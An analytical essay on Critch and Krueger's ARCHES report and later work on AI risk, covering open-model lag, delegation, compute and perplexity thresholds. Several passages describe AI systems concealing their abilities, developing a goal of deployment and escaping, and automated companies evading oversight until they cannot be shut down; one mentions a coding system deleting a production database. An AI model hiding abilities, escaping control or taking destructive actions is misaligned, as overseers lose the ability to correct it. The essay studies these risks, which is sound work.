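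Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases had started with similar lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

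Other estimates of the lag differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own general index; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model in that comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's best models of March and April 2026. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the lag for cyberattacks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

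The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models about four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the longer lag may be more accurate.

All of these figures are short compared with the time institutions usually take to agree on rules. But they leave out the period before a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anyone preparing for replication should count from the day a developer first has the capability, which could add months.

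The leading closed models are even closer in ability to one another than open-weight models are to them. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Even if nobody released open weights again, at least three companies would have systems of nearly the same ability, each with its own customers. Of the four pathways, replication is the best supported by evidence.

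### What would defeat the thesis

One developer could get a lead that rivals never close. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests one way this might happen. Closed developers can train their models directly on feedback from their users, which a developer that gives its model away may never see. The article also says the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, since somebody has to pay for each new generation.

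The difference in power could also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose open models always trail the leaders by four months. If the leaders improve by 8 points in that time, the gap is 8 points, but if AI speeds up research until they improve by 40, the gap is 40. The open models would still get every capability eventually, but a leader might do something irreversible first.

The irreversible step that people discuss most is to make the first system so powerful that it prevents anyone else from building another. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that this plan was logically valid but "politically and socially" crazy. It would alienate the people whose help it needed. He would not worry if ten laboratories were all looking for principles to keep AI technology as a whole from destroying the world and one succeeded. But if all ten were working on a safe takeover of the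 world, he would be nervous that one would think it had succeeded.

This argument is a good reason not to choose the plan, but it is weaker evidence that nobody will carry it out. A developer with a large enough lead might not need other people's approval. The multiplicity thesis therefore depends on rivals staying close enough that no developer gains such a lead, and at the end of 2026 they are close.

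Scarce materials have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. More than 75 years later, only nine countries have them, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make and fairly easy for inspectors to track. Advanced computer chips might slow the spread of AI in a similar way if governments controlled them as tightly. But an AI model's weights are data, and once someone has published them, making another copy costs almost nothing.

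### Would people coordinate in time?

Even if many people soon have many powerful systems, researchers may not need to prepare technical solutions now. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which future people and institutions coordinate by non-technical means, such as treaties and norms, either to avoid building prepotent AI or to make sure it is safe.

Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals called CFCs, as one success that supports this view. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Critch and Krueger also cite the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that maintains the internet's basic protocols by "rough consensus and running code".

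Both examples are successes, but AI lacks some of the features that made them possible. The ozone layer thinned slowly enough to allow 14 years of research and negotiation, whereas an open-weight model may match a new closed one within months. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Internet standards are easier still, because a computer that doesn't use the common protocol can't communicate with the others, so nearly everyone gains by following it. But a developer that ignores a safety agreement may gain an advantage over those that keep it.

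On the pessimistic view, people would struggle to use powerful single/single systems safely as a group unless technical solutions already existed. Critch and Krueger's main example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to algorithmic trading systems belonging to competing stakeholders. US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in about half an hour.

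US market regulators later described how it happened. An investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster and prices fell further. Each program was doing roughly what its owner had set it up to do, and testing one of them alone would not have revealed the loop.

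The fall in futures prices stopped after an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. The crash is good evidence that individually sensible systems can fail together, but it also shows how useful it is to have a shared way to stop them. An exchange can pause its market because all the trades pass through it. AI systems that belong to different companies and countries have no such common point unless people build one.

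Critch and Krueger also cite the First World War, in which commanders had machine guns and mustard gas but lacked tactics suited to them, and unprecedented numbers of people died. The weapons mostly did what the armies using them wanted. This comparison is looser than the one with the flash crash, since the war had many causes and better thinking about machine guns might have made it more efficient rather than prevented it.

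Critch and Krueger's last example is a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly. But if polluting industries sped up the most, they could quickly ruin the environment, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power by destructive means. They suggest that the spread of powerful single/single AI could be similarly destabilising.

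At that speed, the 14 years between the discovery about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol would correspond to about five days. The faster half of humanity might negotiate a treaty in that time, but the slower half would have only those five days to hear about the problem and approve the text. Much of the danger comes from different parts of society changing at different speeds, which can happen even if everyone means well.

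### Preparing without a forecast

Critch and Krueger don't choose between optimism and pessimism, because they think asking which is correct neglects people's ability to influence the outcome. They consider pessimism most useful when it leads people to prevent the outcome they expect. They offer a value judgement, which they call "multi/multi preparedness". For existential safety and the stability of society, they write, "it is wise to think in technical detail" about the problems of multi/multi delegation and their possible solutions before the world becomes unstable enough to need those solutions.

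This makes their position hard to refute with good outcomes. Ten peaceful years with many AI systems could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that people had heeded the warnings, or that the systems weren't yet powerful enough to be dangerous. But preparing is wise only if the danger is reasonably likely, early work would help with it, and the same researchers couldn't do more good elsewhere. Critch and Krueger argue for the danger by analogy and sketch how their research directions might help, but they don't compare these directions with other uses of the same effort.

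The best argument in ARCHES is about timing. If replicating an AI system took decades, researchers could wait until single/single delegation worked and then use real systems to study delegation among more people and systems. If replication took only months, many people would already have the systems by the time that research began.

### How research can help while its products harm

Critch and Krueger use the phrase "flow-through effects" for indirect consequences, where A affects C by affecting B. They expect such effects in research on delegation. Understanding how one person delegates to one system (single/single) should help with the single/multi and multi/single cases, and progress on those should help with multi/multi. Critch compared single/single delegation to clay, which someone who wants to build a sound house may do well to study first.

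Products can have the opposite effect, so Critch and Krueger distinguish research benefits from deployment benefits. The harmful sequence runs as follows:

1. Researchers learn how to make a powerful system reliably do what one user wants.
2. The system becomes worth selling, and developers release it or several like it.
3. Many customers put their own copies to work for different ends, which creates a multi/multi situation that nobody designed.
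4. The copies affect one another in ways that the developers didn't allow for, because they had designed and tested each system for one user at a time.
5. If the systems are powerful enough as a group, the resulting errors endanger people.

The discovery in the first step is still useful to anyone studying multi/multi delegation. The harm comes from deploying it before that research is finished. Society often learns from premature deployment, as stock exchanges did after the 2010 flash crash, but it could not learn from an error that caused human extinction.

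Critch gave the Future of Life Institute a similar example involving transparency research, which helps people see how an AI system works. If a company understands each of its small systems better, it can give instructions to more of them and get more done. Several powerful institutions might then race with large fleets of AI systems. Although each would understand its own systems, none would understand how the fleets interact around the world, and pollution or other harms could build up as a side effect.

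He also argued that solving single/single alignment shortens the time left for everything else. A company can't sell a powerful system that won't do what anybody wants, so it will release the technology as soon as it solves that problem. This gave him a sense of déjà vu, because alignment researchers had long warned that powerful AI would arrive before anyone knew how to align it, and he was now giving them the same warning about their own work.

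The argument is weakest where it assumes that companies won't sell AI systems until they are aligned. Companies have for years sold systems that follow instructions imperfectly, including the coding system that deleted a company's production database. Customers will accept a lot of unreliability if a product is useful enough. Multi/multi delegation has therefore begun without a full solution to single/single delegation, and slowing the research would not by itself have prevented this. Some of that research may make the current mix of systems safer by helping developers replace unreliable systems with better ones.

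The sequence can also break later. A developer could keep a new system for its own use, though given the speed of replication, this would probably often delay the spread of similar systems by only months. The interactions might be mild or slow enough for people to correct them, or the systems might negotiate well enough to help their owners settle conflicts before the conflicts do much damage. Multi/multi research could also keep pace with deployment, which is the remedy Critch and Krueger propose. Critch asked researchers not to let fear of harmful flow-through effects stop their work, but to stay alert to the risks and help build institutions that could make high-stakes decisions about deployment.

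## How the report sorts the paths to catastrophe

Critch and Krueger classify disasters by what the developers of an unsurvivable AI knew and intended, and they list social conditions that make such disasters more likely. This scheme is separate from the four cases of delegation, which are based on the number of people and systems. Those cases help a researcher choose which delegation problem to work on, but they don't show how a disaster would begin.

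The scheme has two tiers. The first consists of five ways in which unsurvivable AI could come into use, each of which leads directly to extinction. The second consists of four social conditions that make those five direct risks more likely.

### Five types of direct risk

Critch and Krueger classify the direct risks with a decision tree about the developers, because they were writing for developers. Someone using the tree works through these questions in order and stops at the first "yes":

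1. Was there no single team with primary responsibility for developing the technology? (Uncoordinated development)
2. Did the team fail to recognise that the technology was prepotent or would become so? (Unrecognised prepotence)
3. Did the team fail to recognise that it was misaligned or would become so? (Unrecognised misalignment)
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? (Involuntary deployment)

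If every answer is "no", the team knew what it had and chose to let it loose, which is voluntary deployment.

In the report's example of uncoordinated development, Group A's system became prepotent by learning from Group B's open-source algorithm. Some members of each group might have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare the groups to countries that keep emitting carbon because each one gains from it. They warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", meaning public algorithms and hardware that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. They want respected assessments of what people could make by combining them. That would be a big job, since even 100 published algorithms form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

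A team may release a system without recognising that it is already prepotent, because the team never checked or its checks failed. The system may also become prepotent after release, when the team has stopped paying attention or doesn't understand what it sees. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that developers might not realise how widely people would copy or use their technology. Checking is harder if the system conceals its abilities, which it might do as part of a plan or because developers kept discarding the versions that alarmed them.

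In a case of unrecognised misalignment, the team knows or suspects that nobody will be able to stop its system, and deploys it anyway to do some great and permanent good. But the team has overestimated how well it aligned the system. Critch described this as trying to take over the world and accidentally destroying it. He thought this scenario led people to focus on single/single alignment, since anyone who wants a machine to fix the world needs it to do what they want.

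Involuntary deployment happens to developers who understand the danger. For example, a well-meaning team may be studying a system it believes is prepotent and misaligned. Someone on the team might release it by accident, hackers might copy it, or soldiers might seize it by force. The system might also develop the goal of being deployed and find a way out. Critch and Krueger also include systems already in use that become unsurvivable against their developers' wishes. A war could cause this without any change to the AI, by leaving humanity too weak to survive effects it could have coped with before.

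Critch and Krueger give three reasons why someone might voluntarily deploy unsurvivable AI. The developers might be indifferent to human survival. They might be a military or terrorist group that hopes to control the technology and threaten its enemies with it. Or they might be ordinary people who have fallen for morally confusing arguments, perhaps ones produced by an AI. Critch thought deliberate destruction was less plausible in the short term than in the long term.

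The military example fits poorly under voluntary deployment, which strictly covers only deployment by people who know that the technology is both unstoppable and deadly. A group that expects to control a technology presumably doesn't believe that it is unstoppable, so the case should already have counted as unrecognised prepotence at the second question.

### Four conditions that make these risks likelier

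The first social condition is an unsafe development race. Two teams compete for the wealth or power they would gain from a successful system, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both may know how hard alignment is and still move staff from safety to capabilities. A race makes all five direct risks more likely. Hurried teams have less time to find out whether a system is prepotent or misaligned and to secure it against theft. A losing military might release its system in desperation.

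Another condition is economic displacement, in which AI systems take over so much of the economy that most people have no economic power left to bargain for humanity's survival. Critch and Krueger argue that this could lead to a machine economy that nobody can stop.

The third condition is human enfeeblement. If machines do most physical and mental work, people may become weaker and worse at making decisions, and then mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable generations. Critch imagined people who had become so bad at arithmetic that they misjudged the risks and didn't notice they should be pressing "the stop buttons everywhere". Critch and Krueger recommend tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory, so that people would notice a decline. They add that most research on how the internet affects health is observational, which makes it hard to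 derive policies from it. For example, if heavy phone users sleep badly, the phones may be keeping them awake, or people who can't sleep may be picking up their phones.

The fourth condition is impaired discussion of extinction risk from AI. Critch and Krueger describe four ways this could come about:

- Too many false alarms teach people to ignore warnings.
- The subject becomes attached to political parties, as climate change has.
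- Researchers stop sharing ideas for fear of spreading dangerous information.
- The whole subject reminds people of science fiction, so they don't take it seriously.

The ARCHES report cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. This is the only condition for which the report proposes no technical research, though it suggests social science might help.

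Unlike the decision tree, the list of conditions is not presented as complete. Critch described it to the Future of Life Institute as just four things that "seem pretty worrisome". The conditions can overlap. Critch and Krueger suggest that employing many people to practise taking over from AI systems might reduce both displacement and enfeeblement, because they would have paid work and keep using their skills.

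### The machine economy

The machine economy is the most detailed account in ARCHES of how a social condition could lead to extinction. It involves "autonomous corporations", companies that run without human managers or workers, and proceeds in five steps:

1. Autonomous companies outcompete human institutions and replace them. Idealists may have founded the early ones to make finance or supply chains more efficient or transparent.
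2. Some of the companies move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials.
3. Together, the companies can maintain and expand an economy without any humans. People can no longer influence them by refusing to work, buy or sell.
4. The machine economy is now prepotent. Nobody developed or deployed it as a whole, so nobody has taken responsibility for making it safe. This makes it a case of uncoordinated development.
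5. By the human fragility argument, its waste or its use of resources would probably kill people. They might survive if the leading companies agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, for reasons that didn't depend on what humans produce.

In the later stages Critch described to the Future of Life Institute, AI delegates hold board meetings every five seconds, while humans hope the economy won't use up the oxygen or cool the Earth by 30 degrees to make its supercomputers run faster.

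The argument depends most heavily on the move from the third step to the fourth, which assumes that people who can no longer use trade as leverage can't stop the machine economy. But people who can't strike or boycott could still pass laws, send inspectors, cut cables or bomb power stations. To be prepotent, the economy would have to withstand all of that even if every human agreed to stop it. Being self-sufficient wouldn't be enough, since people cut down forests all the time even though forests don't need to trade with humans.

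An obvious objection is that shareholders, governments and courts would intervene long before then. People who have lost their jobs to machines may still own shares in the companies, and shareholders can change how a company is run. Governments can tax, regulate or take over a company, and courts can order it to close. ARCHES says little about why all of these interventions would fail.

Critch tried to fill this gap in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the post, companies adopt software that automates their managers' jobs, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each of the usual safeguards fails for its own reason:

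- Board members are overwhelmed and can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
- Regulators can't follow the transactions, because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no useful paper trail.
- Courts look for harm to consumers, but consumers are getting a wealth of cheap goods.
- In one version of the story, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

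By the time everyone recognises the danger, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended. In the version with competing countries, governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them.

This explains well why people might act too late, but less well why they couldn't act at all. That depends on the companies' defences, and the shorter versions of the story never describe how the companies acquire them. A faster version explains a little more. In it, automated organisations pay mining and construction companies to help build fortified facilities, and win over the public with free houses and food, though states would still have to let this happen.

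*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with a less certain ending. In the worst case, humanity goes to war with the companies or dies out before it can organise a defence. In the best case, people shut the companies down, which causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. If people can shut them down, the production web isn't prepotent as ARCHES defines it, even if doing so causes terrible harm.

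Critch and Russell point out that the oil industry is very hard to shut down or even regulate, although humans built it, and that the same was true of tobacco for many years. But both industries had human owners, workers and customers to defend them, and many governments did eventually restrict smoking. A fully automated industry would have no workers to lobby for it, though it might have many customers, and it could act much faster. Critch and Russell want institutions that can monitor how computer systems interact around the world and check whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them. They compare this to food regulation, which protects people from amounts of lead too small for anyone to notice in a single meal.

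Critch's post also argues that intervening against one company may achieve little. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, competition might automate the economy whichever company went first. His versions of the story differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and in how banks respond, but they all end in extinction. They illustrate the idea but give little evidence for it, since he wrote every version to end that way.

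### Trying out the tree

Some invented cases are easy to classify. In all of them, the technology ends up killing everyone:

- A mining company sends robots to the seabed and expects them to wear out within a year. They learn to build replacements from the ore, and nobody can find them all. This is unrecognised prepotence.
- An alliance of governments builds an unstoppable system to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It knows that nobody will be able to switch the system off, but doesn't realise that the system will keep going until crops can't grow. This is unrecognised misalignment.
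- A laboratory is studying a system that it knows to be unstoppable and deadly. A contractor steals a copy and sells it to someone who runs it. This is involuntary deployment.
- A sect that wants humanity to end builds such a system and releases it. This is voluntary deployment.

In a harder case, a company sells software for running farms, hospitals and waterworks. It warns customers to keep their old equipment, because without it they couldn't remove the software, which would slowly ruin the water supply. Governments scrap the equipment anyway to save money, and the company can't withdraw the software because it was sold outright.

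A single team developed this software and foresaw both its prepotence and its misalignment. The team didn't want the software to become unsurvivable, so the case counts as involuntary deployment, the same category as the theft from the laboratory. But nobody stole anything here, and none of the questions concerns the governments that made the fatal decision. If the team hadn't foreseen the prepotence, the case would count as unrecognised prepotence, even though the governments would have done the same thing.

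One of Critch and Krueger's own examples, a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth uninhabitable, doesn't fit their decision tree well. If rival teams built the systems, Critch and Krueger classify the war as uncoordinated development, or as voluntary deployment if one team knew that joining in would make the war unsurvivable. But the tree first asks whether a single team was responsible. If none was, the war counts as uncoordinated development, and the question of what a team knew should never come up. They seem to use the categories more loosely than the tree allows, as descriptions of what went wrong, several of which can be true at once.

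### Is the tree exhaustive?

Critch and Krueger call the decision tree exhaustive, and it is in the narrow sense that every question has a yes-or-no answer and the last category takes whatever is left. But an exhaustive classification is easy to make. Critch and Russell observe that sorting all disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but useless. Critch and Russell's own tree borrows the method of fault-tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every possible failure. They describe its category for technology with no single responsible creator as a hedge against the other categories leaving something out.

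Uncoordinated development plays the same role in the 2020 tree. If 40 engineers on a team of 500 believe their system is prepotent and their managers disagree, it is unclear whether the team has recognised the danger. Critch and Krueger suggest that uncoordinated development may be the better description when developers are too disorganised to have a clear view. This keeps the tree complete, but it puts a disagreement within one company in the same category as an economy that nobody designed.

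That is a serious weakness, because Critch told the Future of Life Institute that most of the likeliest risks were in this category. He added that they were hard to define and that he didn't know how to solve them. The tree therefore doesn't distinguish among the risks that worried him most, although it carefully separates the ones he considered less likely.

The tree is also exhaustive only for the deployment of unsurvivable AI, so it doesn't cover a deadly virus that people design with the help of AI and then release themselves. Critch and Krueger mention such "hazardous deliverables" but leave them out of their research directions.

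The focus on developers hides failures by users and institutions, as a story in *TASRA* shows. Scientists publish an algorithm that predicts, among other things, whether someone is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom turn to theft because they can't find work. The police use it to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the algorithm learns to predict more arrests. Critch and Russell classify this as harm for which no one in particular is responsible, although the scientists should be easy to identify. Responsibility is diffuse because so many others decided how to use the algorithm. Their description of the category covers both creating and using a technology, but the question in their tree is only about who created it.

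The 2020 tree covers users' actions mostly as things that developers failed to foresee or prevent. This is reasonable for a report addressed to developers, who need to know what to check before a release. It would be a poor guide for legislators, who also need to know which hospitals, employers or ministries could cause a disaster with a product that its makers fully understood. The four social conditions partly make up for this, since a whole society can become dependent or stop discussing a danger without any developer intending it.

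### Comparing risks with delegation

Delegation is about stakeholders, the people or institutions on whose behalf a system acts, whereas the decision tree is about developers. The number of developers doesn't determine the number of stakeholders. For example, one company might build a system that serves a hundred governments.

| Risk or condition | Can it arise with one stakeholder and one system? | What more stakeholders or systems can add |
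|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Yes, if several groups developed parts of the system | Economies or wars that nobody planned |
| Unrecognised prepotence | Yes | Systems that are prepotent only as a group |
| Unrecognised misalignment | Yes | Harm from systems that coordinate badly |
| Involuntary deployment | Yes | More copies to steal and more ways to lose control |
| Voluntary deployment | Yes | More people who might choose it |
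| Development race | No, it needs at least two competing teams | More rivals and more pressure |
| Economic displacement | No, except for one system able to run a whole economy | Companies that can trade without humans |
| Human enfeeblement | Only if one system serves a whole society | Loss of skills among millions of separate users |
| Impaired discussion | No, it needs many people, but the number of systems hardly matters | More interests that can distort the debate |

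The first row is a case of single/single delegation if Group A's system serves only Group A, even though Group B unknowingly supplied the ability that made the system prepotent. Research on how one person controls one system could still help Group A notice the change and stop it in time. The machine economy, by contrast, fits what Critch told the Future of Life Institute, that diffusion of responsibility becomes visible only when there are several stakeholders or several systems.

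Enfeeblement can result from a very large number of single/single relationships. Each person may have an assistant that does exactly what they ask, but the danger comes from everyone losing the same skills at once. Critch and Krueger list this as a possible side effect of solving single/single delegation, along with developers in a race becoming more willing to deploy their systems.

All five direct risks can therefore begin with one stakeholder and one system, so the decision tree alone is no reason to prefer research on larger groups. The case for that research rests more on Critch's judgement that the most likely disasters are those that nobody in particular is responsible for. Neither he nor Krueger estimated how likely each type was. Someone who expects a single laboratory to misjudge a single system could accept their classification and still prioritize single/single research.

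## What the report proposes for many people and many systems

If the most likely disasters are ones that no single party is responsible for, many parties will have to find ways to take responsibility together. Critch and Krueger set out four objectives for AI with several stakeholders, then propose four research directions for the multi/multi case. They spend only a few pages on each direction and leave most of the details to later researchers.

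### Four objectives for shared control

The broadest objective is to make it easier for governments, companies and other groups to govern powerful AI together by exchanging reliable information and commitments. For example, two countries that share a system for monitoring pollution might show each other what data it collects and promise not to change its settings without the other's agreement. A committee may be safer than a single institution because its members can pool what they know. The members also all want to survive, while only one may care about a particular project, so survival should carry more weight in their joint decisions.

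Sharing control could also reduce the pressure to race. A company has reason to hurry if it expects that whoever builds a powerful system first will decide how people use it. If the system takes account of several users' beliefs and values, a rival can have a say without winning. Critch and Krueger imagine two teams that agree in advance on which of them would probably win. They could then combine their work and give the likely winner slightly more influence. But the leading team gives up the most by sharing, and it may be confident enough to prefer the race.

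Another objective is to reduce "idiosyncratic risk-taking", in which one group takes a risk for reasons that others don't share. For example, a government might accept a small chance of human extinction to advance its political programme. A second group that doesn't care about the programme but would also die in the disaster has good reason to object. Such objections help only when the groups disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. Two governments that both fear a third might willingly take the same risk.

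The last objective is to build "existential safety systems", organisations of people, machines or both whose main job is to protect the public from extinction-scale dangers. They might watch for factories that could easily make a destructive technology, forecast dangerous inventions, warn of conflicts between powerful institutions, or send shutdown commands to other AI systems. Some government agencies may already qualify. But such an organisation could misuse its power, so countries would insist on a share of control. If they couldn't agree on how to divide it, the organisation might never get built. A system that could shut down all the others would also be close to the all-powerful guardian that Critch warned against.

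Critch and Krueger admit that collaboration can make things worse. Institutions that depend on one another can fail together, and errors can arise when their operations become entangled. Committee members may come to believe whatever the group believes, and they may collude against outsiders. Competition law exists partly to prevent such collusion, so it is awkward for AI companies to share control even when their motives are good.

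Responsibility can also become diffuse, because each member expects the others to deal with a danger they all know about. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90 percent of dangerous faults. Two such reviewers working independently would catch 99 percent. But if each relaxes because the other is checking too, and catches only 65 percent, together they catch about 88 percent, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone. Critch and Krueger don't try to settle when shared governance is better than separate governance.

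### Deciding who needs outside oversight

Nobody can inspect every computer program, so outsiders need a rule for deciding which developers to inspect. Critch and Krueger propose research on "capacity oversight criteria", which would describe what a group needs to build a prepotent AI system. These resources might include data, processing power and communication bandwidth, and groups with enough of them would have to register and accept audits. Some US farming rules similarly apply only to farms above a certain size, output or amount of stored fuel. The aim is to sort computing activities into those that are obviously safe, those that need the developer's own precautions, those that need an outside regulator, and those that nobody should be allowed to carry out.

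The criteria could describe what is necessary to build a prepotent system or what is sufficient. Suppose every group needs at least 100 units of some resource, and 1,000 units are enough for any competent group. Regulators can ignore a group with 90 units and should inspect one with 1,100. A group with 500 might be dangerous or harmless, depending on how clever it is. A limit of 1,000 would miss clever groups that need less, and a limit of 100 would burden many harmless ones. Critch and Krueger think even people who dislike regulation could agree to oversight of anyone able to build a prepotent system. Such an agreement would be hard to apply because nobody knows either threshold.

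Researchers can't find the numbers by building prepotent systems to see what happens. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, by measuring how processing speed, memory and parallel computing affect a program's ability to beat humans or other programs. They also suggest studying contests in which one side learns much faster than the other. They hope these findings will lead to a theory that predicts, without a contest, which of two systems would dominate.

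Such a theory could be useful long before prepotent AI is possible. Two populations that want technology distributed fairly might sign a treaty that forbids either from becoming "relatively prepotent" with respect to the other. For example, one country's automated industry might be able to divert the rivers that a neighbour depends on, and the neighbour's people might be unable to stop it even if they all acted together. The industry would be prepotent relative to the neighbour but not relative to humanity, as long as the rest of the world could still intervene.

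A treaty against relative prepotence limits the gap between two parties but not how powerful either side's AI becomes. Two countries could both double the power of their AI every year without breaking the treaty, until both had systems that nobody on Earth could stop.

The research itself could do harm. Experiments in which AI systems compete for dominance may select for systems that are good at dominating in general. Malicious groups would learn from published results what to acquire. Critch and Krueger also compare published limits to highway speed limits, which lead most people to drive at or very near the limit. Developers might likewise buy slightly less computing power than would trigger an audit. If danger begins at 100 units and the limit is 99, all developers may stop at 99, and one small improvement in efficiency could then make all their systems dangerous at once. Critch and Krueger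 therefore advise regulators to assume, when setting limits, that many developers will stop just short of them.

### Compute thresholds

The main legal thresholds use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10^26. Compute is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and regulators can count the chips it depends on.

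In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

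The threshold stayed fixed while the compute needed for a leading model fell, which is a different failure from the one Critch and Krueger warned about. McCandlish gives no indication that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law, and a developer doing that would have had little reason to stop far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold offsets about two years of that decline.

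The disclosure also weakens plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to one plan that would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, the plan would give those advances to people nobody is monitoring. One commenter replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the most powerful Claude models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

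### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI's proposed yardstick measures the model rather than the computers that trained it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model's "loss" is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a perplexity of 4.

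Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

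Their goal of limiting AI relative to people is close to Critch and Krueger's goal of preventing prepotence. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a theory for predicting from a perplexity score whether people could stop the model. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

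Four days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures and a critique. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code.

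A limit based on loss would not account for large differences in ability among OpenAI's own models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the critique, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit between the two would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit that only just allowed GPT-4 might have allowed nearly all of the progress in between.

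Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming the number in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite on any test containing a Z. Auditors would notice this, but they might struggle with a company that changed how it divides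 text into tokens and claimed a good reason for doing so.

Larsen and colleagues also explain that developers waiting at a limit can keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large training run. If the limit loosens, or one company breaks it, the stored improvements could produce a sudden jump. Thieves could also steal them in the meantime. This is a worrying difference from speed limits, since a driver held to 100 kilometres an hour is not building a faster engine. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because delay has value and companies could add other limits later.

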